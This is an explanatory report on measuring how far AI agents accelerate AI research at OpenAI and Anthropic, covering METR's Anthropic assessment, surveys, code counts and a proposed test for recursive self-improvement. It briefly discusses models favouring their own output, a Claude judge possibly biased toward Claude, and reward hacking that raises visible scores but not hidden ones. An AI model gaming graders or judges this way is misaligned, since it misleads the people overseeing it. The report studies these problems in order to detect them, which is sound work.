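OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, and with success rates this different, such a change could distort the trend. If agents did only these two kinds of work and monitoring made up 20 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate would be about 36 percent. If researchers learned to delegate more monitoring and its share rose to 60 percent, the success rate would rise to 57 percent with no change in the agents.

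The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's September figures left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, and that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. The newer figures count only unaided successes.

Doubling an AI agent's success rate does not double the researcher's speed. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and writing the agent's instructions and checking its result take 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23 percent, the average time per task falls from 180 to about 159 minutes, making the researcher 1.1 times as fast. At 46 percent, it falls to 117 minutes, or 1.5 times as fast. Partly finished work from failed attempts could raise these speeds, and mistakes the check misses would lower them.

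The researchers find agents useful enough to run many of them. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. These figures measure activity, and an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

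Anthropic measures the share of work that AI leads, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share regularly. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. By that standard, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The share weights tasks by the time a person would need, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. The share does not measure the rate of progress, which is the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

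### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An agent can finish a task but do it less well than a good employee would. In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to have AI do some of his own work, and it failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to more of the organization's regular work, from planning research projects to graphic design. The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders judged the results by the standards Epoch AI expects of its staff. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

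Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so models with similar combined benchmark scores can differ greatly in practical usefulness.

None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

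These weaknesses could limit AI research more than an average of 82 percent suggests. An agent that relies on its first attempt gains little from a larger budget, a problem the agents also had in RE-Bench. And if it prefers its own output to better work, having it review its own work won't help much. But Epoch AI studies AI and doesn't train leading models, so the test is weaker evidence about jobs such as finding bugs in a training run.

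### Randomized trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure how much AI helps its users, with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers then recorded how long each task took. They had expected AI to shorten the work by 24 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time.

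The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes a follow-up study in which newer models appeared to speed developers up meaningfully. The true gain was probably larger than measured, because some developers stayed out of the study, or kept certain tasks out of it, when they expected AI to help.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks. AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes and the other five to 55 minutes, so the work goes 1.6 times as fast. If the developer leaves four of the 20-minute tasks out of the study, the measured speedup is only 1.2 times.

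Developers also now run several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure. A developer working on three tasks in parallel may take longer on each and still finish more in a day. For these reasons, METR considers this kind of trial unreliable and is exploring other methods, including automatic analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

The developers in the first trial believed AI had sped up the work they had just done, when it had slowed them down. Their mistake is probably more relevant today than the slowdown, because many of the larger estimates of AI's benefit come from asking people.

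### What staff report

In METR's survey of technical workers, estimates of the benefit from AI ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's technical report on that model, gives a much higher figure of four times. According to gentic.news, this is the median answer from 130 research staff whom Anthropic polled in March 2026 about their output with the model.

The same system card puts the acceleration of Anthropic's overall progress "well short of" a doubling and says that it is mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. The two statements may conflict less than they seem to, since research also needs computing power, which a faster engineer doesn't supply. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has suggested that the overall speedup is roughly

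(speedup of labor)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

If labor becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research becomes 2.1 times as fast. That is still more than double, so either the staff overestimated their gain or computing power limits research more than it does in the formula.

METR criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had cited the survey in arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR concluded that the results were weak evidence because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the survey was poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low.

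METR also noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions, and the later poll could have the same problem. In the 2025 trial, developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the poll's respondents overestimated by the same factor, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. This is only a rough guide, because people who have used AI every day for a year may judge its effect more accurately, or less accurately if they have forgotten how long the work used to take.

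People can also report a speedup accurately and still overstate the value of the help. Suppose someone uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken eight hours by hand. The speedup is eightfold, but they would never have spent eight hours on the chart, which might be worth only an hour and a half of ordinary work to them. Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks". The more of them people do with AI, the more a speedup measured on their current tasks overstates the value they have gained.

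OpenAI asked its staff what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer among 101 people was 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power. If a team with agents and 60 percent of its staff is worth as much as a full team without agents, then each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. That is within the range of METR's survey and far below fourfold. The question was hypothetical, but respondents had to compare agents with staff and computing power, which they understand well.

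### Eight times as much code

Output can be counted without relying on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per person per day into its codebase as in 2021 to 2024. AI Brief (2026) reports that the company cautions that lines of code overstate productivity.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. In his simplest model, a researcher produces code and also does other work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments:

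research output = code^α × other work^(1−α)

Here α is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at about half. If AI helps only with coding, the amount of other work stays the same and output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This model assumes that researchers go on spending half their time coding. In reality, when coding gets faster, they might do less of it and spend the time on whatever is now holding them back, or they might do more of it because an hour of coding has become so productive. Which they do depends on how well code can substitute for other work. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with different elasticities of substitution. These are the results for three of them, assuming that researchers divide their time in the best way:

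| Elasticity of substitution | Coding is faster by | Time now spent coding | Overall gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The overall gain hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding and more on other work, so coding must have become enormously faster for the total to rise eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they code for most of the day, and a much smaller speedup explains the same total.

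The table also suggests that Anthropic could test the argument by recording what share of their time researchers spend coding. If that share were still about half, as it was before AI, the elasticity would be about 1.

Kwa's result depends on a new line of code being worth as much as an old one, apart from the ordinary decline in value as code becomes plentiful. But AI may write longer programs for the same task. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, and Kwa's central estimate is 1.8. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.8 to correct for this leaves 4.4 times as much code and an overall gain of about 2.1.

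Much of the new code may also be of little use. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggests that if AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half of the code has very little value, the real increase is less than threefold. In Kwa's simplest model, the overall gain would then be about 1.6-fold.

Kwa answers the first objection by pointing to when the rise happened. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of this period, and by Kwa's account newer models don't write much more verbose code, so longer programs can't explain most of the rise. This deals well with the concern about length but less well with the one about usefulness, because people have more reason to write code they could do without when it is easier to produce. Kwa sees a lot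 of such code at METR.

Other errors are harder to estimate. AI probably helps less with the most important code, which people have to write and check carefully. Researchers may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Anthropic's count includes code for its products as well as for research. In the other direction, Kwa assumes that AI gives no help with work other than coding, which is surely too low.

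Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times per researcher, and he considers less than 2 unlikely. The objections seem strong enough to make about 1.6 plausible too. By Greenblatt's formula, gains of 1.6 to 2.8 times per researcher make research as a whole about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Even a 2.8-fold gain per researcher, spread over the 16 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is less than 7 percent per point, well below the 15 percent that Cunningham and colleagues calculated for self-sustaining acceleration.

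### A fast step in a slow process

Kwa's researchers can change how they work when code takes little effort to write. If a project instead needs a fixed amount of each kind of work, speeding up one step helps much less. For example, a ten-day project might involve five days of writing code, two of reviewing it and three of deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

| What changes | Coding | Review | Decisions | Total | Speedup |
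|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 days | 2 days | 3 days | 10 days | – |
| Coding is eight times as fast | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 5.6 | 1.8 times |
| Coding takes no time | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 times |
| Coding is eight times as fast, but review takes twice as long | 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 7.6 | 1.3 times |
| Coding is eight times as fast and review four times as fast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.1 | 2.4 times |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, which the company described as a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Anthropic now also has an automated Claude reviewer check changes before they are merged. But in the example, even if coding and review took no time, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast, because people would still need three days for decisions.

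### Who makes the better research decision

Anthropic compared the next steps that Claude models proposed at points in real research sessions with the steps its staff had chosen. According to gentic.news, Claude Opus 4.5 had the better proposal 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview did 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

A separate Claude model decided which proposal was better, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code*. This is a serious weakness because Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work. A judge with this bias could put Claude above 50 percent even if its proposals were no better than people's. The 13-point rise is better evidence than the 64 percent score, because a constant bias would have raised both scores. But the newer model might have learned to write proposals in a style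 that the judge tends to choose.

The judge also rated plans rather than results. Anthropic could carry out both proposals in a random sample of cases and see which led further, though this would take extra compute for experiments. Even then, the test would cover only single steps, while someone who directs a project for months also has to choose the question and notice when the whole approach is failing.

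OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers give some indication of whether people or AI supply the larger ideas. According to The Rundown AI, the researchers complained about agents' judgment and "AI slop", and they credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in coming up with ideas.

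## How fast AI companies are improving their models

Code counts, surveys and success rates describe the work that goes into AI research, but they don't show whether the resulting models are improving faster. To judge that, an outsider needs information about models a company has not released. METR got access to this information at Anthropic in 2026, and its assessment, published on November 5, is the strongest evidence so far from inside an AI company.

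### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's own list of what it studied, which also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

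*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself. METR therefore worked from the company's records of how they performed, and Anthropic could decline individual requests. For models that were never released, METR used the date when most Anthropic employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as the public models. Release dates alone can mislead, because a company that starts holding its models back for longer will appear to have slowed down.

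METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free tokens (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized Anthropic's redactions.

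### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. It may not hold for work such as choosing a research question.

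The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also estimates each task's difficulty from which models succeed at it, which requires an assumption about how the difficulties are spread out. The harder the hardest tasks are assumed to be relative to the rest, the more points a model gains by passing them, so the same results can look like a large jump by the newest models or like ordinary progress. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The published benchmark scores therefore don't establish a doubling by themselves.

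Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort the comparison. Anthropic also had a period of relatively slow progress before late 2025, which may make the later speedup look larger.

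Saturation could also hide some recent progress. Anthropic's models are getting close to the top score on more and more of its benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

### How much of it AI caused

Anthropic's models could be improving faster because the company trains them with more computing power, has hired more people, found better methods that it would have found anyway, or uses AI to help with the research. METR had the records of training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. The other explanations were harder to separate. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about how much of the speedup came from AI.

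METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It judged that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. This estimate is subjective, METR calls it substantially uncertain, and readers can't see most of the reasoning behind it.

AI mostly helps in ordinary ways. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more experiments. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that this might change soon.

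More experiments also need more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the speedup to less than half. He uses Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computing power. If AI doubles labor and the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress becomes twice as fast. The extra labor alone would have made it 1.46 times as fast, so labor accounts for 46 percent of the gain.

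METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this, because experiment compute is a separate budget. But Tadepalli's argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, not its accounts. Anthropic could probably afford the extra chips, since its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. There is also no single right way to divide the credit between chips and ideas, because extra chips are useful only if someone has ideas to test on them. But the division matters a lot for self-sustaining acceleration, because only the part that comes from AI labor counts toward it.

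How much AI is helping depends considerably on its share of the speedup. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a twofold speedup, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI instead of twice, so AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast.

| Overall speedup | Share due to AI | Speedup without AI | Factor added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 80% | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
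| 3 | 80% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

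The most important omission is probably the estimates of algorithmic progress. They might show whether Anthropic needs less and less computing power to reach a given ability, a trend that is central to the growth models and that benchmark scores show only indirectly. METR also gave no figures for individual stages of training, so outsiders can't tell whether the speedup came from pretraining or from reinforcement learning, which may run out of easy gains at different times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this finding, which may be METR's most important because the growth models depend so much on bottlenecks.

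METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details. Publishing everything would have let other people debate how to interpret the redacted evidence. It would not have ended the argument, because METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to read it.

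### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic had already written in its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research substantially without yet doubling the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems. The company still rated the risk from automated research as low. A reader's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes that rating as less confident than before because Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

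METR read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Nobody can measure research speed to within 1.5 percent, so, as METR suggested, "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

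The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is crossed when the pace doubles. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had raised a related problem in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report. Anthropic had focused mainly on whether AI could fully automate research, and METR objected that AI might speed up research substantially long before then. Five months later, METR found roughly that kind of speedup at Anthropic.

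### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither company seems to have had a comparable outside assessment. The nearest thing to a measure of AI's growing role at OpenAI is the 100-fold rise in the share of research compute that goes to its coding agents.

Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, a 100-fold rise means agents started with at most 1 percent of the research compute. If their share rose from 0.01 to 1 percent, they would still use little of the compute. If it rose from 0.5 to 50 percent, they would use half of it and might be crowding out the experiments they were meant to support. Either way, the figure measures how much compute OpenAI uses for agents, not how much they contribute to its research. For Google DeepMind, the public evidence is mostly about single systems such as AlphaEvolve, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. That saving is little evidence of how fast the company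 as a whole is improving its models.

Outsiders can still compare the companies' released models. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models. These models brought a one-time jump in performance and made later progress two to three times as fast. In a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist found that the 2024 speedup came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup at that time, and their rate of improvement only about doubled in late 2025.

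So each company may have sped up once, by about the same factor, when it learned to do reinforcement learning on a large scale. As nostalgebraist points out, nobody credited coding agents with the speedup in 2024, because they weren't good enough yet. This is a good objection to attributing the doubling to AI, and METR partly accepts it, allowing that other causes played a large role in late 2025. METR could not publish its reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause by October 2026.

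### One rise or many

A doubled pace is consistent with either the first year of a compounding process or a single improvement, such as a new training method or a useful coding agent, that made research twice as fast but would not speed it up further. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's steeper trend after 2024 was roughly a straight line.

A third possibility is that the pace hardly changed and Anthropic's models made one large jump. The public models are consistent with this, with the jump at Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos seems to belong to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models, so the jump might reflect a one-time increase in size. Skeptics, including the technology writer Ramez Naam, doubted that the jump was as large as it looked. One possible reason for doubt is that a company may tune its models more closely to the benchmarks it uses itself.

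The unreleased models are evidence that the change wasn't only a jump, because they came later and continued the steeper trend. Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also matches the data quite well.

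More scores should help decide between these readings. dprkay estimates from the graph that AECI is now rising by about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier pace about 15. The table shows how many points Anthropic's best model would gain after October 2026 if the old pace returned, the new pace lasted, or the pace kept doubling every year.

| Months later | Old pace returns | New pace lasts | Pace doubles every year |
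|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 15 | 17 |
| 12 | 15 | 29 | 42 |
| 24 | 30 | 58 | 126 |

A return to the old pace would probably be visible by the spring of 2027. Steady and compounding improvement would take longer to distinguish. After six months they differ by about 2 points, while the interval around a single model's score on Epoch AI's index can span 7 points. By October 2027 they differ by 13 points, which should be enough to distinguish them unless the benchmarks have saturated. In that case, compounding improvement could look steady.

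### What forecasters made of it

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thinks the doubling is more significant than it sounds. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) covers how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. A model's ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and compute grows no faster than before, progress in algorithms must triple for the total to double. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size and causes of the speedup are uncertain.

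Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and there is no extra compute for experiments, making that progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labor, the square of the speedup. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means that researchers do ten days of work in a day, which would help more than giving each of them ten colleagues.

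This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls, where their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. People voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The agreement also depends on experiment compute growing no faster than before. By Cotra's method, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labor, but only about 3 times if experiment compute is also double what it would have been.

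Cotra also considers what would happen if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers further so that they build still better models sooner. She says a "naive" extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year.

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues supports a more cautious conclusion, even with Cotra's numbers. If the entire tenfold gain in labor had come during the year in which AECI rose by 29 points, labor would have grown by about 8 percent per point. If labor makes up half of research effort, effort rose by about 4 percent per point. In their calibration, self-sustaining acceleration required effort to rise by 15 percent per point, or about 7 percent with the higher estimate of algorithmic progress. The calibration is rough, and this comparison assumes that a point on Anthropic's index is about equal to one on Epoch AI's. But the comparison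 suggests that continued acceleration would still depend on more chips.

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project moved closer to Cotra's. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, all the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress a lot. Before that, even the author with the earliest forecast had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

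The forecast's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, Anthropic. Cotra's extrapolation relies on much the same evidence, so both would lose most of their support if Anthropic's pace fell back in 2027.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI but friction reduces the gain in each round. This resembles Burtsev's model, in which only a fraction of each advance survives checking and testing. Lambert argued in an earlier essay on what could slow an intelligence explosion, *State of play of AI progress*, that competition between companies or countries was probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025, and that building AI was still a very human problem. METR's estimate is compatible with his view, since a lossy process can also double the pace of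 research, but it means that the losses have so far been smaller than many informed people expected. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

Forecasters were even more doubtful a year earlier. In a pilot study in August 2025, experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 8 percent. If METR is right, one company was already halfway from the normal pace to a threefold one by October 2026. The superforecasters' 8 percent now looks too low, though that company may be ahead of the others and the second half could be harder.

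## How to test for recursive self-improvement

Forecasters have had to judge recursive self-improvement mainly by how fast one company's models improve, but a company can speed up for many reasons. A direct test would compare what successive systems need to make an improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes such a criterion. A system must help produce its successor, and the successor must then show a recursive gain, by making a comparable further improvement with less work or a larger one with the same resources. This must continue along a chain of systems, with the same evaluator and way of counting work throughout.

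The improvements have to be comparable because a fixed target gets easier to reach as a system gets closer to it. A system that scores 90 on a benchmark needs less work to reach 95 than one that scores 80, even if it is no better at research. Sunehag therefore measures each improvement relative to the system that made it.

### A test over several generations

Researchers could run such a test as follows:

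1. Decide which parts of the system may change (its harness, its weights or its training method) and keep everything else the same.
2. Choose a reference problem outside the system, such as speeding up a program that trains a small model, and set aside held-out tasks for grading.
3. Give the first system a fixed budget to improve the reference program, and grade the result on the held-out tasks.
4. Give the same system a second fixed budget to build its successor.
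5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with each successor. Every system starts from the original reference program, with the same information and no record of earlier attempts on it.
6. Repeat the whole chain with different random seeds. Alongside it, run a control chain in which the first system builds every successor.

The control chain shows whether later systems are better at building successors. If both chains end with equally good systems, handing the work to each successor brought no benefit.

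Here are two invented results, giving the average improvement that each generation makes to the reference program:

| Generation | Levels off | Compounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 13% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 13.2% | 17.3% |

Every generation in both columns does better than the one before, so both chains meet Sunehag's criterion for three rounds. In the first column, the extra gain shrinks from 2 points to 1 and then to 0.2, and later generations would hardly get past 13 percent. In the second, each generation achieves 1.2 times the improvement of the last, and at that rate the tenth would improve the program by 52 percent.

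The compounding chain is easier to confirm. Suppose repeated runs of the same system have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the true gains were 14.4 percent for the third generation and 17.3 percent for the fourth, researchers would need about 17 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the fourth beats the third. If the gains were 13 and 13.2 percent, they would need about 3,500 runs of each. A test can therefore rule out strong compounding with fairly few runs, but it can't distinguish a very small recursive gain from none.

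Researchers could instead fix the size of the improvement and measure how much work it takes. Sunehag points out that this amount can't keep falling forever. If an improvement takes 1,000 steps at first, and each successor saves at least one step, the number of steps can fall at most 999 times. Researchers running a long test eventually have to require larger improvements.

### Better researchers and harder problems

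Real research doesn't go back to the original program each time. It continues from the latest version, where the easy improvements are gone. To see both effects, researchers could give two generations the same two programs, one fresh and one that already contains many improvements. These numbers are also invented:

| Researcher | Fresh program | Already improved program |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 10% | 7.5% |
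| Its successor | 12% | 9% |

The successor is 20 percent better on either program. But in practice the first system would work on the fresh program and its successor on the improved one, so progress would slow from 10 to 9 percent per round. Recursive self-improvement can therefore occur even as progress slows. Progress would speed up only if the successor were more than a third better than the first system.

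Anyone who saw only the 10 and the 9 would probably conclude that the systems were not getting better at research. Burtsev recommends separately estimating the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty over several development cycles.

### Counting human and machine work

"Less work" is ambiguous when people and machines share the work. Suppose an improvement takes 100 hours of human work and 1,000 hours on a graphics chip with one system, and a comparable improvement takes 40 human hours and 5,000 chip hours with its successor. With one person working 40 hours a week and plenty of chips, the second improvement takes one week instead of two and a half.

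Suppose a research task that used to take 100 human hours and 1,000 chip hours now takes 40 human hours and 5,000 chip hours. Whether it costs less depends on prices. If human work costs $150 an hour and a chip costs $2 an hour, the total falls from $17,000 to $16,000. If a chip costs $3 an hour, the total rises from $18,000 to $21,000. Sunehag therefore counts human hours and chip hours separately. Burtsev would combine them at fixed prices and measure research ability by how much cheaper it becomes to complete a stable set of tasks at the same quality.

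Sunehag's accounting also explains how AI progress could accelerate without recursive self-improvement. Each advance might take more total work than the last but arrive sooner because agents do most of the work in parallel.

### False positives and how to control for them

A successor may do better only because it has more computing power. A fixed dollar budget doesn't fully prevent this. If the price of running a model falls tenfold between generations, $1,000 buys ten times as many tokens. Researchers should use the starting prices for every generation and the same amount of computing power to build each successor.

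People can also help between generations in ways that no one records, such as by repairing a crashed run, rewording the instructions or picking the most promising of several successors. Researchers should write the instructions in advance, log every intervention and count the hours. Some human work comes from outside the company. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tasks, reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new projects supporting model training involved environments for reinforcement learning. If a successor is better because contractors built new training tasks for it, researchers should count the contractors' hours too.

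A stronger outside model is another hidden source of help. In the main run of AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent, the research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the agent proposing rewrites on Claude Opus 4.7. Srikanth and colleagues chose the more capable model to propose rewrites because this cost much less than testing them. That is a sensible way to find a better agent, but in a test of self-improvement it would be unclear how much of the gain came from the stronger model's knowledge. Each generation should therefore use only models that are part of the system under test.

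Leaked solutions are a problem here, as in the speedrun, so the reference problem has to be private or newer than the training data of every system in the chain. Notes passed from one generation to the next are harder to handle, because general lessons about research are a legitimate source of recursive gain, but a note containing the answer to the reference problem is a leak. Testing on a second reference problem that no earlier generation has worked on would help to show whether a gain came from general lessons or a leaked answer.

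Comparing the visible score with the hidden score on the held-out tasks would reveal reward hacking. If the visible gain rose from 10 to 12 to 15 percent over three generations while the hidden gain stayed at 9 percent, the systems would be getting better at raising the visible score but not at research.

A saturated measure usually causes the opposite error by hiding real improvement. If no change could improve the reference program by more than 13.3 percent, even a chain of rapidly improving systems might show gains of 10, 12, 13 and 13.2 percent. Researchers can check whether people can still improve the best result. They can also record the resources each generation uses to reach a 10 percent gain, which may keep falling after the final gains level off.

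### How much luck adds

When a system tries many changes and keeps the one with the best score, it favors lucky changes. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and their measured scores vary independently around the same mean in a bell curve. Luck alone will put the best score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and higher than that in almost half of such searches.

| Equally good candidates | Average lead of the best one over the mean |
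|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |

Luck can even look like recursive gain. If each generation tests ten times as many candidates as the last, its best score will keep rising by chance, even if none of the candidates is a real improvement. The rises get smaller, so the results would closely resemble the chain that levels off.

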